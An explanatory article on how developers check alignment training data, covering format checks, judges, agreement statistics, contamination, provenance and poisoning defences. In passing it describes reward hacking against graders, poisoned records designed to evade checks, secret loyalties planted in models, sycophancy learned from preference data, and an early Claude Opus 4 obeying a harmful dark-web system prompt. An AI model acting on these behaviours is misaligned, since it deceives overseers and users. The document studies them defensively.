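# Checking alignment training data: what machines can verify and what needs human judgment

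## What is being checked, and how to tell whether a check works

Alignment training data are the examples, comparisons, graded tasks and documents that developers use after pretraining to shape how an AI model behaves. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to continue text, most of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of such a model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

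The later training does more than tidy up answers. It also affects what the model refuses to do, when it defers to its users, and how it acts when a goal conflicts with a rule, so a fault in the data can turn into a fault in behaviour. Checking the data means looking for such faults before training starts, in a dataset that may hold millions of records. (A record is one item of training data: a prompt with its answer, say, or a single document.)

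### The data

A demonstration is a prompt with an answer worth imitating. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes one from the authors' research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The user designs cybersecurity for a regional power grid, where a person must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity. Attacks now move faster than the approval process, so the user asks whether to raise the limit for automated defences to 20% or 25%. The answer leaves the choice of limit to operations staff, executives and possibly regulators, sketches a tiered scheme, and returns to a 2019 incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. In training, the model receives the prompt and learns to predict the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Usually only the answer counts towards the training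 score, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert gives an example of two replies that could form a pair, both to someone who is panicking and has a presentation tomorrow. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls panic a normal reaction and suggests a single run-through and then some rest. Developers can use such pairs to train a separate reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones, then train the main model towards high scores. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on the pairs themselves. Both methods make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

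The word "relative" matters for checking. The standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that the chosen answer wins at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A label therefore doesn't show whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, the model can still learn from a comparison when every answer in it is wrong, or when every answer is right.

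Some labels are assigned by which model wrote each answer, without any comparison of the answers themselves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a model whose developers released everything, including the training data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for 125,000 of the preference pairs in that data, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and a model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.

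A graded task consists of a prompt and a means of scoring whatever the model writes, with no answer to imitate. In mathematics, as *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out, the grader compares the result with a known answer, and in programming it runs a suite of tests. The reward is 1 or 0. Lambert's example of a checkable instruction is to write a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can test. During training the model writes several answers to each task and the grader scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that graded tasks teach judgement by scoring answers with a program, whereas training on preference pairs teaches taste by using a learned judge.

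When a program can't grade a task, a language model may grade it using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "Hard Rule", including one that requires exactly five artefacts and another that requires the response to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The tag marks how important a criterion is, but it can easily be misread as marking how checkable the criterion is. Whoever checks a graded task has to check the grader or rubric as well as the prompt, because a wrong grader rewards wrong answers every time the task comes up.

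Synthetic documents are texts that a language model writes to resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories. Kutasov and colleagues produce them from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and act. Claude lists about a hundred document types, splits these into several thousand subtypes and drafts documents for each. A new instance of Claude then reviews and rewrites every draft. Related work, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), commonly starts from one specification, breaks it into target facts or values, and generates many documents that each reinforce a few of them. A model is then trained on such documents as raw text, with no user or assistant turns. The aim is to change what it expects of the world, or of AI systems, before it learns from conversations.

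*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents about compassion with training on question-and-answer pairs of similar content. Only the answers in the pairs counted in training, and they averaged 74 tokens, so that model learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens, compared with 5.12 million for the model trained on documents. Because all the text in a document counts, a checker can't skip the scene-setting or a minor character's lines. Kutasov and colleagues don't allow their documents to quote Claude behaving badly, even in passing, because a model might learn from the quotation that it behaves that way.

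### Programs, judges and people

Nobody reads all of the training data. The post-training data in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follow the Olmo 3 procedure, consist of 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. Reading the demonstrations alone, at a minute each, would take one person more than seventeen years of full-time work. Various kinds of software therefore do most of the checking.

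A program check is a fixed rule that software applies to a record, giving the same verdict every time. It can test whether a file parses, whether the final answer equals 42, or whether the unit tests pass. It takes almost no resources per record, but it covers only what the rule specifies.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or flag records. Kutasov and colleagues used one on transcripts in which an AI had an unethical shortcut to its goal; the judge had to confirm that the AI did not take it. No one could write this check as a rule about strings of characters, because there are endless ways to describe taking a shortcut. But the judge makes errors of its own. These vary enough between judges and tasks that each judge's errors need to be measured before anyone relies on it.

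The people who check data range from paid labellers to subject specialists. As a rule of thumb for preference data, Lambert says that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Averaging labels from more readers reduces noise, which is random scatter, but asking the same judge again doesn't reduce bias, which is a consistent lean in one direction. Lambert also estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label costs less than a cent.

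*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rubric for whole datasets that either a reader or an LLM judge can fill in. Its ten dimensions include the source of the data, the annotators and the quality assurance. The rubric is meant to guide expert judgement, not replace it. The paper also warns against trusting data just because humans wrote them or distrusting data just because a model did, since both kinds can contain errors and biases.

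### Four questions to ask about a fault

Which of these checkers can do the job depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is there a reference answer, meaning a standard of correctness that exists independently of whoever is checking?
2. Does the fault show in one record, only across the dataset, or only in the trained model?
3. When checkers disagree, has one of them made an error, or do they hold different values?
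4. Is someone trying to get past the check?

A maths problem has a reference answer, and so does a programming task with a sound test suite, but the panicking speaker example does not. Many records combine properties that have to be checked in different ways. In the museum task, anyone can check the count of five, a good encyclopedia can settle whether the artefacts come from different periods, and only the reader's reaction can show whether the result is intriguing. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each property has a reference answer than to ask this of the whole record. Preference labels need particular care. An answer key can prove the chosen answer wrong without proving the label wrong, since the rejected answer may be worse.

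Some faults, such as a wrong sum, are visible in a single record, but others appear only when many records are compared. In their guidance for rewriting prompts, Kutasov and colleagues complain that a lot of the system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) begin with "You are". Each of these prompts is fine on its own, so a judge that reads one record at a time would pass them all, and the dataset would still be monotonous. Other faults appear only after training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* concerns a habit of agreeing with the user that a model can pick up from neutral-looking preference pairs.

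Suppose two people label the replies to the panicking speaker and choose differently. If one of them misread the instructions, a second look will fix the error. But if one thinks comfort matters most on the night before a talk and the other thinks brisk advice does, both have read the record correctly, and a third vote produces a majority without correcting anyone. They are making a value judgement, a choice between answers that depends on what matters more, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The power-grid demonstration also involves a value judgement about whether an AI should name a threshold when an expert asks for one. Lambert considers it an open question in the field whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal.

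Most faults get in by accident, through a broken script or a tired labeller. But someone who plants poisoned data, records meant to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want, can try many versions and submit those that pass the check. A check's error rate on accidental faults is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches deliberate ones. Similar pressure can arise without an attacker. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the grader rewards, including outputs that exploit gaps in the grader. Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the program that looks for sentences starting with g would give full marks to "Goldfish. Goldfish. Goldfish."

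### Error rates, precision and kappa

A false pass is a faulty record that a check accepts, and a false alarm is a sound record that it flags. Counting either requires knowing whether at least some records are faulty or sound, so the check is run on a gold set, a small set of carefully labelled records. The false-pass rate is the share of faulty records that the check accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound records that it flags.

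Precision, the share of flagged records that are really faulty, is a more practical measure. It depends heavily on how common the fault is. Suppose a check has a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and we run it on 100,000 records.

| Faulty records | Caught | False passes | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
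| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same check, but with ten faulty records, a person reviewing the flagged records reads about 5,000 sound ones to find nine faulty ones. Rare faults also make the gold set harder to build. With 1,000 faulty records in 100,000, a random sample of 500 would contain about five, too few to estimate a false-pass rate, so whoever builds the set has to search for faulty records or create some.

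Often there is no truth to compare with, only two raters. The obvious figure is the share of records on which they agree, but it flatters them when nearly everything gets approved, since two people approving at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) use it in *Reliability without Validity* as their main measure of LLM judges, rather than exact match, which is the share of items on which the judge and human labels are the same.

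Suppose two raters each approve 82% of 1,000 records and agree on 85%.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A approves | 745 | 75 | 820 |
| A rejects | 75 | 105 | 180 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

If each rater approved 82% of the records at random, both would approve 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of them and both would reject 0.18 × 0.18 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 70%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.49, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, at least one rater rejected 255 records, but both rejected only 105 of them. That is 41% agreement on the possible bad records, compared with 85% agreement overall.

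Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on how well the raters agree. If each rater had approved half the records, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Comparing kappas between datasets with very different mixes is therefore risky. The common labels for kappa values ("moderate", "substantial") are conventions with arbitrary cut-offs.

### Reliability and validity

A checker is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it checks the same record. It is valid if its verdict reflects the property it is supposed to measure. The usual test of reliability is to run the checker twice and compare the verdicts. Norman and colleagues call consistent verdicts necessary but insufficient, and give the example of a judge that always picks answer A, whatever A contains. Its verdicts are perfectly consistent but unrelated to what the answers say. Swapping the order of the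 answers reveals this problem, because a judge that responds to content will pick the same text in either position.

Program checks are reliable by construction, so what needs testing is their validity. The goldfish program gives the same result every time it runs on the same poem, but it can't judge poems. With human labellers, reliability is more often the problem. Someone may judge the same pair differently after seeing a hundred others, even though the average over many labellers is still close to what people in that group prefer.

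A high kappa doesn't establish validity either. Two raters who share a misconception, or two LLM judges with similar training, can agree on every record and be wrong on all of them. Comparing their labels with reference answers would reveal the errors. Where there are no reference answers, validity can only mean agreement with a particular person or group, and someone has to specify which.

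## Format, duplicates and missing data

Format checks run first because every later check depends on them. An LLM judge can't grade an answer that sits in the wrong field.

### Fields, roles and templates

A schema lists the fields that each record must have and the type of each, such as text for a prompt and a number for a score. Testing records against it proves that the training code can read them, but very little about what they contain. For example, a script that fails to fetch an answer may write "None", Python's word for a missing value, and that string passes a test for text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, therefore has a separate rule that removes any pair in which either answer is None.

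The schema can also be wrong for the data. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic language models. Their general document filter reads a field called "text", which chat records don't have, so it would have dropped every chat record. The developers gave chat data its own checks, starting with a rule that every assistant turn must have exactly one of two reasoning fields.

A chat record holds a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant or tool. Before training, a chat template joins the messages into one string with markers around each turn, and a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens. A loss mask, a row of ones and zeros, then marks the tokens that count towards the training score. Verma lists rules for this mask. It must be as long as the token list, and it must contain at least one 1, because otherwise the model trains on nothing. User and system turns need zeros,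 or the model learns to imitate the prompt. Tool results also need zeros, or the model learns to invent them. The assistant's tool calls need ones.

A stricter check compares the result with an independent reference. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Amazon that runs every record through the training software's data pipeline and fails it if the tokens or mask differ from those produced by the model developer's official template and tokenizer. Across three training frameworks and five models, they found 12 faults in tokens or masks. In 11 of these, training continued without an error message and the loss (the model's prediction error) fell as usual. In one case the mask gave a zero to the end-of-reply token, so training never taught the model when to stop. That mask would have satisfied all of Verma's rules about length and roles.

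According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a difference as small as a missing newline or a trailing space between the training format and the deployed one can significantly degrade a model. Laguna's developers re-render the conversation after every generation step and require it to match the stored text exactly. But the text can match even when the roles are wrong. If someone has labelled a user's message as the assistant's, the template will mark it as text for the model to learn to write.

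### Truncation

Every training run has a maximum record length. Software can shorten longer records, which may remove the end of an answer, or drop them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) drops records above 2,048 tokens from a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and above 1,024 tokens from a set of Reddit summaries. A program can check that the remaining records fit and count the dropped ones, but it can't determine whether the dropped records were the only careful answers to hard questions.

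A length limit also misses text that was cut off at an earlier step, because losing its ending makes the text shorter and more likely to pass. In a pilot for *Jais 3*, machine translation often truncated long mathematical derivations, and the developers reduced mathematics from 31% to about 14% of the tokens they planned to translate.

### Duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a key from chosen fields of each record and looks for keys that occur more than once. How well this works depends on which fields are chosen.

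Near-duplicate search usually relies on MinHash, which cuts each text into overlapping fragments and estimates a similarity *s*: the number of fragments two texts share, divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Each text gets a set of short numerical fingerprints, and any one fingerprint agrees between two texts with probability *s*. Most *Jais 3* sources use nine groups of 13 fingerprints, and two texts become candidates if a whole group agrees. The chance of that is

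1 − (1 − s^13)^9,

which comes to 99.8% at a similarity of 0.95, 69% at 0.85 and 8% at 0.70. So the method has a false-pass rate that anyone can calculate in advance.

The choice of fields also affects deduplication. For search transcripts in *Jais 3*, MinHash by default compared text that included the Wikipedia passages the model had retrieved, which outweighed the rest of the record. The program would have removed 2,177 records, 99.95% of them wrongly. With the retrieved text excluded, it flagged two records, one of them wrongly.

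Even with the right fields, the method measures only how similar the spelling is. Suppose one prompt asks whether it's safe to drink wine after taking ibuprofen, and another asks about having a beer with the same painkiller. One labeller preferred a cautious answer to the first, and another preferred a breezy answer to the second. The prompts share few fragments, so the search never compares them. If they did match, the program would keep one record and delete the other, which would remove the contradiction without settling which label was right. Exact matching has a similar gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* builds its key from the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, so two records with the same answers but opposite labels have different keys and both stay in the dataset. Finding such conflicts requires comparing meanings and labels together, as *First-Order In-Context Shapley*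 (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does for human preference data.

### Overlap with test sets

A model that has trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Overlap checks look for runs of words or tokens that appear in both the training data and the test. Some matches are harmless. One *Jais 3* scan matched 111,089 lines, but the developers kept 95,400 of them, which shared only widely quoted text such as Quranic verses or standard instructions.

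False passes are a much bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind the Olmo 3 model for records that set the same task as a test question in different words. They then ran the overlap checks from several model releases on the matching pairs. No single check removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the checks removed 10.87% of the pairs for the programming test CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP, another programming test.

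The same search found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles (the developers have since fixed this). Exact matching easily finds such copies when run on the right data, but Ettinger and colleagues had focused their overlap checks on an earlier stage of training. They also report that the first version of their checker failed on one reading test because of a preprocessing problem and processed another incorrectly. A broken checker can report no matches, just as a working one would on clean data. One safeguard is to plant a known test question in the data and see whether the checker flags it. Wen and colleagues do something similar where a tolerance could hide a fault. Their check inserts that fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault.

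The UltraFeedback dataset has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, scored by GPT-4. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) counts 811 prompts in it from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a question posted on a model-sharing site, YodelJudo credits the Allen Institute for AI with showing the overlap and asks whether it affects a model already trained on the data. The data-tools company Argilla later released a version of the dataset without those prompts and lists it in *preference datasets for dpo*.

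It's less clear how much the overlap inflated anyone's results. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a model on the 811 TruthfulQA records alone, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on all of UltraFeedback raised it to 69.3. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), removing prompts that overlapped with a test for reward models raised scores on that test. An overlap check proves that two texts match, but measuring how much the match distorted a score takes a separate experiment. Until someone runs one, the score is poor evidence in either direction.

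### The UltraFeedback scores

A range check confirms that each score is a number within the permitted limits. The UltraFeedback dataset would have passed this check, and its files were well formed. Each answer had an overall score, a written critique, and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following.

In 2023, staff at Argilla sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by the rating of the chosen answer and found that many of the highest-rated answers were bad. When they displayed the critiques next to the scores, they found highly negative comments beside a score of 10. The GitHub user dvsrepo (2023) explained in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers given the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, often 10. dvsrepo had gone through a few hundred records with a score of 10, and most of the answers were useless according to their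 critiques. Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 suspect examples and reported the bug.

A popular version of UltraFeedback makes preference pairs by taking the highest-scored answer as "chosen" and a random one of the other three as "rejected". The bug caused some answers that GPT-4 had rated lowest to be labelled "chosen", so training made them more likely.

Once people knew what to look for, they could write a program to find it. Argilla's team ran a small sentiment classifier over the critiques and found about 1,800 records with a score of 10 and a critique classified as negative. But the classifier made mistakes. It rated one critique 99% positive even though the text said that the model hadn't followed the instruction and had provided no output.

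A simpler check needs no language model. It compares the overall score with the average of the four separate ratings and flags any answer that has 10 for the first and a very low figure for the second. Both numbers were in the dataset all along, but a range check looks at one field at a time, and the contradiction was between fields. Argilla used the separate ratings to build its own pairs, and dvsrepo reported that avoiding the overall score gave a better model. (Even correct scores leave open which qualities should count for most, a value choice that *Helpful or Safe?* finds in the chosen and rejected labels.)

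### What never reached training

All of these checks examine records that are present. A program needs a manifest to detect a missing dataset. The manifest lists every dataset intended for the run, with its record count and a fingerprint of its contents, and the program compares this list with what the training code loaded.

Anthropic describes such an omission in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's testing and safety. Early versions of the model often obeyed harmful system prompts. One version, told that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic later found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the only cause, and fixing the behavior took several kinds of changes to training. But a manifest that named the dataset would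 have exposed the gap before training, which format tests could not have done.

Parts of records can go missing too. The same system card describes about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment that entered the pretraining data without the system prompts explaining their fictional setting. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a company invented for the experiment, as if it were real. A manifest would have listed those transcripts as present, so catching the fault would have required a rule that each transcript include its system prompt.

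The training code itself has to produce the list of what the run loaded, because people's accounts of what they used can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. A correction stated that the training data also drew on the public test set, although the reported scores came from a separate set. Token counts supplied with the data can also be wrong. When the *Jais 3* developers recounted their tokens, some of the supplied figures were off by a factor of up to eight. Even a complete manifest does not guarantee good data. Winata and colleagues note that the machine-readable descriptions one major conference now requires for new datasets do not measure the data's quality.

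### Where the missing rules come from

Programs enforce the rules someone has thought of. People found out which rule was missing by reading records in the UltraFeedback case and by following up strange behaviour in the Claude Opus 4 case.

The records that a program discards are also worth reading. *Jais 3* reports three defects that its developers found in their filter this way. A list of common Arabic words lacked vowel marks, so the filter rejected 56% of a collection of religious texts that use these marks. A rule about capital letters removed 22.4% of a news source because of acronyms such as CNN. The list of offensive words matched parts of ordinary words, including the word for "customer". The filter applied its rules as written each time, and its logs would have shown many bad documents removed.

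Each discovery can then become an automated check. Wen and colleagues end every diagnosis with a proposal for the check that would catch the same fault again with the least effort, and a human reviewer decides whether to add it to the next version.

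## Provenance: where the data came from and who wrote it

A manifest can show that the right datasets reached a training run, but not that they came from the people named as their source. A record's provenance is where it came from, who or what made it, and what has happened to it since. Software can protect the later history very well, but the origin is much harder to check.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

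A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash under a modern hash function. So anyone who saved a record's hash can recompute it later to see whether the record has changed.

But someone who edits the record may also be able to replace the saved hash. A digital signature on the hash prevents this. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

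This still leaves the signer free to edit the record, sign the new version and deny that the old one existed. An append-only log, preferably one that someone else runs, makes this detectable. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe such a log for the certificates that identify websites, and note that the mechanism would work for any data. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left, the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

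g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), root = H(g, h)

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies only c and g. The checker hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get h, combines h with g, and compares the result with the published root. For a log of 150,000 preference pairs, a proof needs at most 18 hashes.

Suppose three more entries arrive. The new root is H(old root, l), where l is a hash that covers the three new entries. Anyone who saved the old root needs only l to confirm that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered one of them, the operator couldn't find an l that combined with the old root to produce the new one.

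A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people, so Laurie and colleagues treat the log as a trusted third party.

None of these tools can show that the first entry was true. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out an internet standard for logging signed statements. It notes that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and can leave other statements out of the log. Hashing, signing and logging the UltraFeedback dataset would have made later tampering detectable, but it would not have corrected the scores of 10 given to useless answers.

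Signing a statement makes its issuer accountable, since the issuer can't later deny having made it. IC3's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, includes digital signatures and provenance tracking among its best practices. The guidance also calls for signed, append-only ledgers, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

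### One preference pair, from contractor to training run

Suppose a contractor for a data vendor chooses the gentler of the two replies to the person panicking about a presentation, and everyone involved uses hashes, signatures and logs correctly.

| Step | What a machine can confirm | What rests on someone's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contractor picks a reply | Which account submitted the choice, when, and after how many seconds | That the account's owner read both replies and made the choice |
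| The vendor delivers a batch | The file matches the hash that the vendor signed | That the vendor changed no labels before signing and had the right to sell the data |
| The developer cleans the batch | Running the logged script on the logged input gives the same output | If a language model rewrote any replies, which version did so, unless the log recorded it |
| The pair joins the training mix | The manifest contains the pair's hash | That the manifest lists everything the developer will use |
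| The training code loads the mix | The hash of the loaded data matches the manifest | That nobody altered the code that reports the hash or fed in other data |

Language models now write many of the replies, so the history of a pair starts before the contractor sees it. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a private set of synthetic Japanese speech about handovers between care workers. All 113 clips in the reviewed set had an identifier, audio and a transcript. But the name stored for the generating model was an alias that could point to different versions over time, the clips had no record of which code and speech software had made them, and one checking prompt had no version number. Nobody can reconstruct such details afterwards, because if two sources could have produced the same text and the record doesn't store which one did, the files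 are identical either way.

A mistake of this kind would corrupt the labels themselves in some preference data. In some Olmo 3 pairs, a large model wrote every chosen answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, so the label records which model wrote the answer. A script that mixed up the two models' output files would reverse the labels without causing a hash mismatch.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists claims that a developer can sign about a training run, such as the dataset hashes, the code version, and the start and end times. The signature ties these claims to the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can present them as claims about a different model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform records the hashes itself. So far, the prototype works only for fairly simple models that use tabular or image data. The platform signs everything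 with a single key, so a verifier has to trust whoever controls that key.

### What the labels on public datasets are worth

A licence states what others may do with a dataset, for example whether they may use it commercially. Outsiders have audited licences more thoroughly than any other part of provenance, because licence labels are public.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known audit, traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for alignment fine-tuning. More than 70% of the licences were unspecified on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data. Hugging Face listed 66% of the licences analysed there under a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. Annotators then searched papers and repositories by hand, which cut the unspecified share from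 72% to 30%. So more than half of the datasets with unspecified licences did have one, but not where a program would look for it. Even the corrected entries record only what a dataset's creators stated, and creators who compiled other people's text may not own the rights to it.

Later audits cover many more datasets and models but mostly assume that the licence labels are correct. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models to finished applications. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's licence left out restrictive terms that were in the model's licence. Their prototype program, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses, could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. A program can compare two licences well, but it can't tell whether the original label was correct.

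*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file in 96.5% of 3,338 datasets. A dataset can name its licence on its web page without including the file, so this figure doesn't show that licence documentation has got worse since 2023. The same audit found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declare any training dataset. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) also tracks how licence terms disappear between datasets, models and applications. It gives the same 7.1% as a limit on its coverage and notes that the labels are self-reported. Developers who declare their datasets may well be more careful than those who don't, so the undeclared data could have more licensing problems.

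The EU's AI Act requires companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data from every stage of training, including alignment. This should make it harder for a company to leave out a whole category of data without lying publicly. But the summary doesn't list individual records, so readers can't use it to find out whether a particular preference pair went into training or who labelled it.

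### Whether a person made the label

AI labels cost much less than human ones, so crowd workers have a reason to let a chatbot do their work. This is a problem for a developer who paid for human labels, even if the AI labels look good, because if many workers use the same model, their labels share its biases. Model-written text can also pass on other traits of the model that wrote it.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. They also cite a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research, reported using them for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 100 of the 155 researchers had collected free text from crowd workers, 38 of them to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written responses.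 This counts researchers who noticed, so it can't be read as the share of responses that AI wrote, and it probably misses cases. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, the figure was 60%. (Nine of the 155 respondents reported using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

To spot AI-assisted responses, the researchers mostly looked for an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Only five of the 44 used an automated detector. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet feasible to reliably tell human responses from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced free text. Detectors do much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or when it differs from the text they were built on, and text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify.

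Prolific reports far better results for its own detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Missing none of 125 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.4%. The 125 surveys also came from only five systems, each run 25 times, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch other systems.

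Prolific's researchers then applied the detector to about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1%. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform, they flagged around 16% of 400 responses. If nearly all of the 4,800 respondents were human, the detector rarely flagged human responses by mistake. But the results don't show how many AI responses it missed, because those went unflagged, like most human ones. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to take part, objects that outside researchers can't verify the results without access to the detector.

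In 2025, Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. In the Prolific study, three chatbots took the survey and beat the human respondents on nearly all quality measures. The responses the detector had flagged in the field were poor, however, and lead author Andrew Gordon thinks they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. So attention checks remove careless people and crude scripts but don't remove competent chatbots.

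Comparing workers' labels with trusted ones may not reveal that a worker used a chatbot either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers labelled texts from published research. Agreement between language models and human coders closely tracked agreement among the human coders, while the crowd workers agreed with those coders less than the models did. On tasks like these, a worker who had a chatbot do all the labelling would probably look more reliable than one who did the work honestly.

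A preference label is harder to trace than free text because it is only a choice between A and B, so even a perfect text detector would have nothing to analyse. Evidence has to come from how the labelling took place: how long each choice took, whether the worker could copy the replies into another program, or whether the work happened in-house under supervision. Some of the researchers in the survey disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating more laborious, but a worker can still retype the text or photograph the screen.

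### The case for tracking everything

Every check on training data relies on the checker having seen all of the data. An attacker who can add a file to the training run after the checks can bypass them. For this reason, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for tamper-proof tracking of training data. Forethought worries most about secret loyalties, in which planted records train a model to secretly serve one person's interests. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

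Forethought's preferred plan has three parts. Companies prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit the trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. They can use the record to filter the data before training and to investigate when an audit finds something odd. Without the record, auditors have to look for a hidden behaviour with no idea what might have caused it, and Forethought expects a plan without it to fail eventually. As of January 2026, it suspected that frontier companies were auditing their models but had neither of the other protections reliably in place. It wants research on the problem now, partly because the tracking infrastructure would take time to build.

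Tracking provenance doesn't stop people who are allowed to add data. If an employee adds a poisoned file through the normal process, the log will contain the file, the employee's name and proof that nothing has changed since. If a supplier's data was bad before the supplier signed it, the signature is still valid. Forethought includes insiders in its threat model and also describes an attacker who uses access to a partly trained model to design innocuous-looking data for that model. It suggests that companies accept data generated midway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its provenance.

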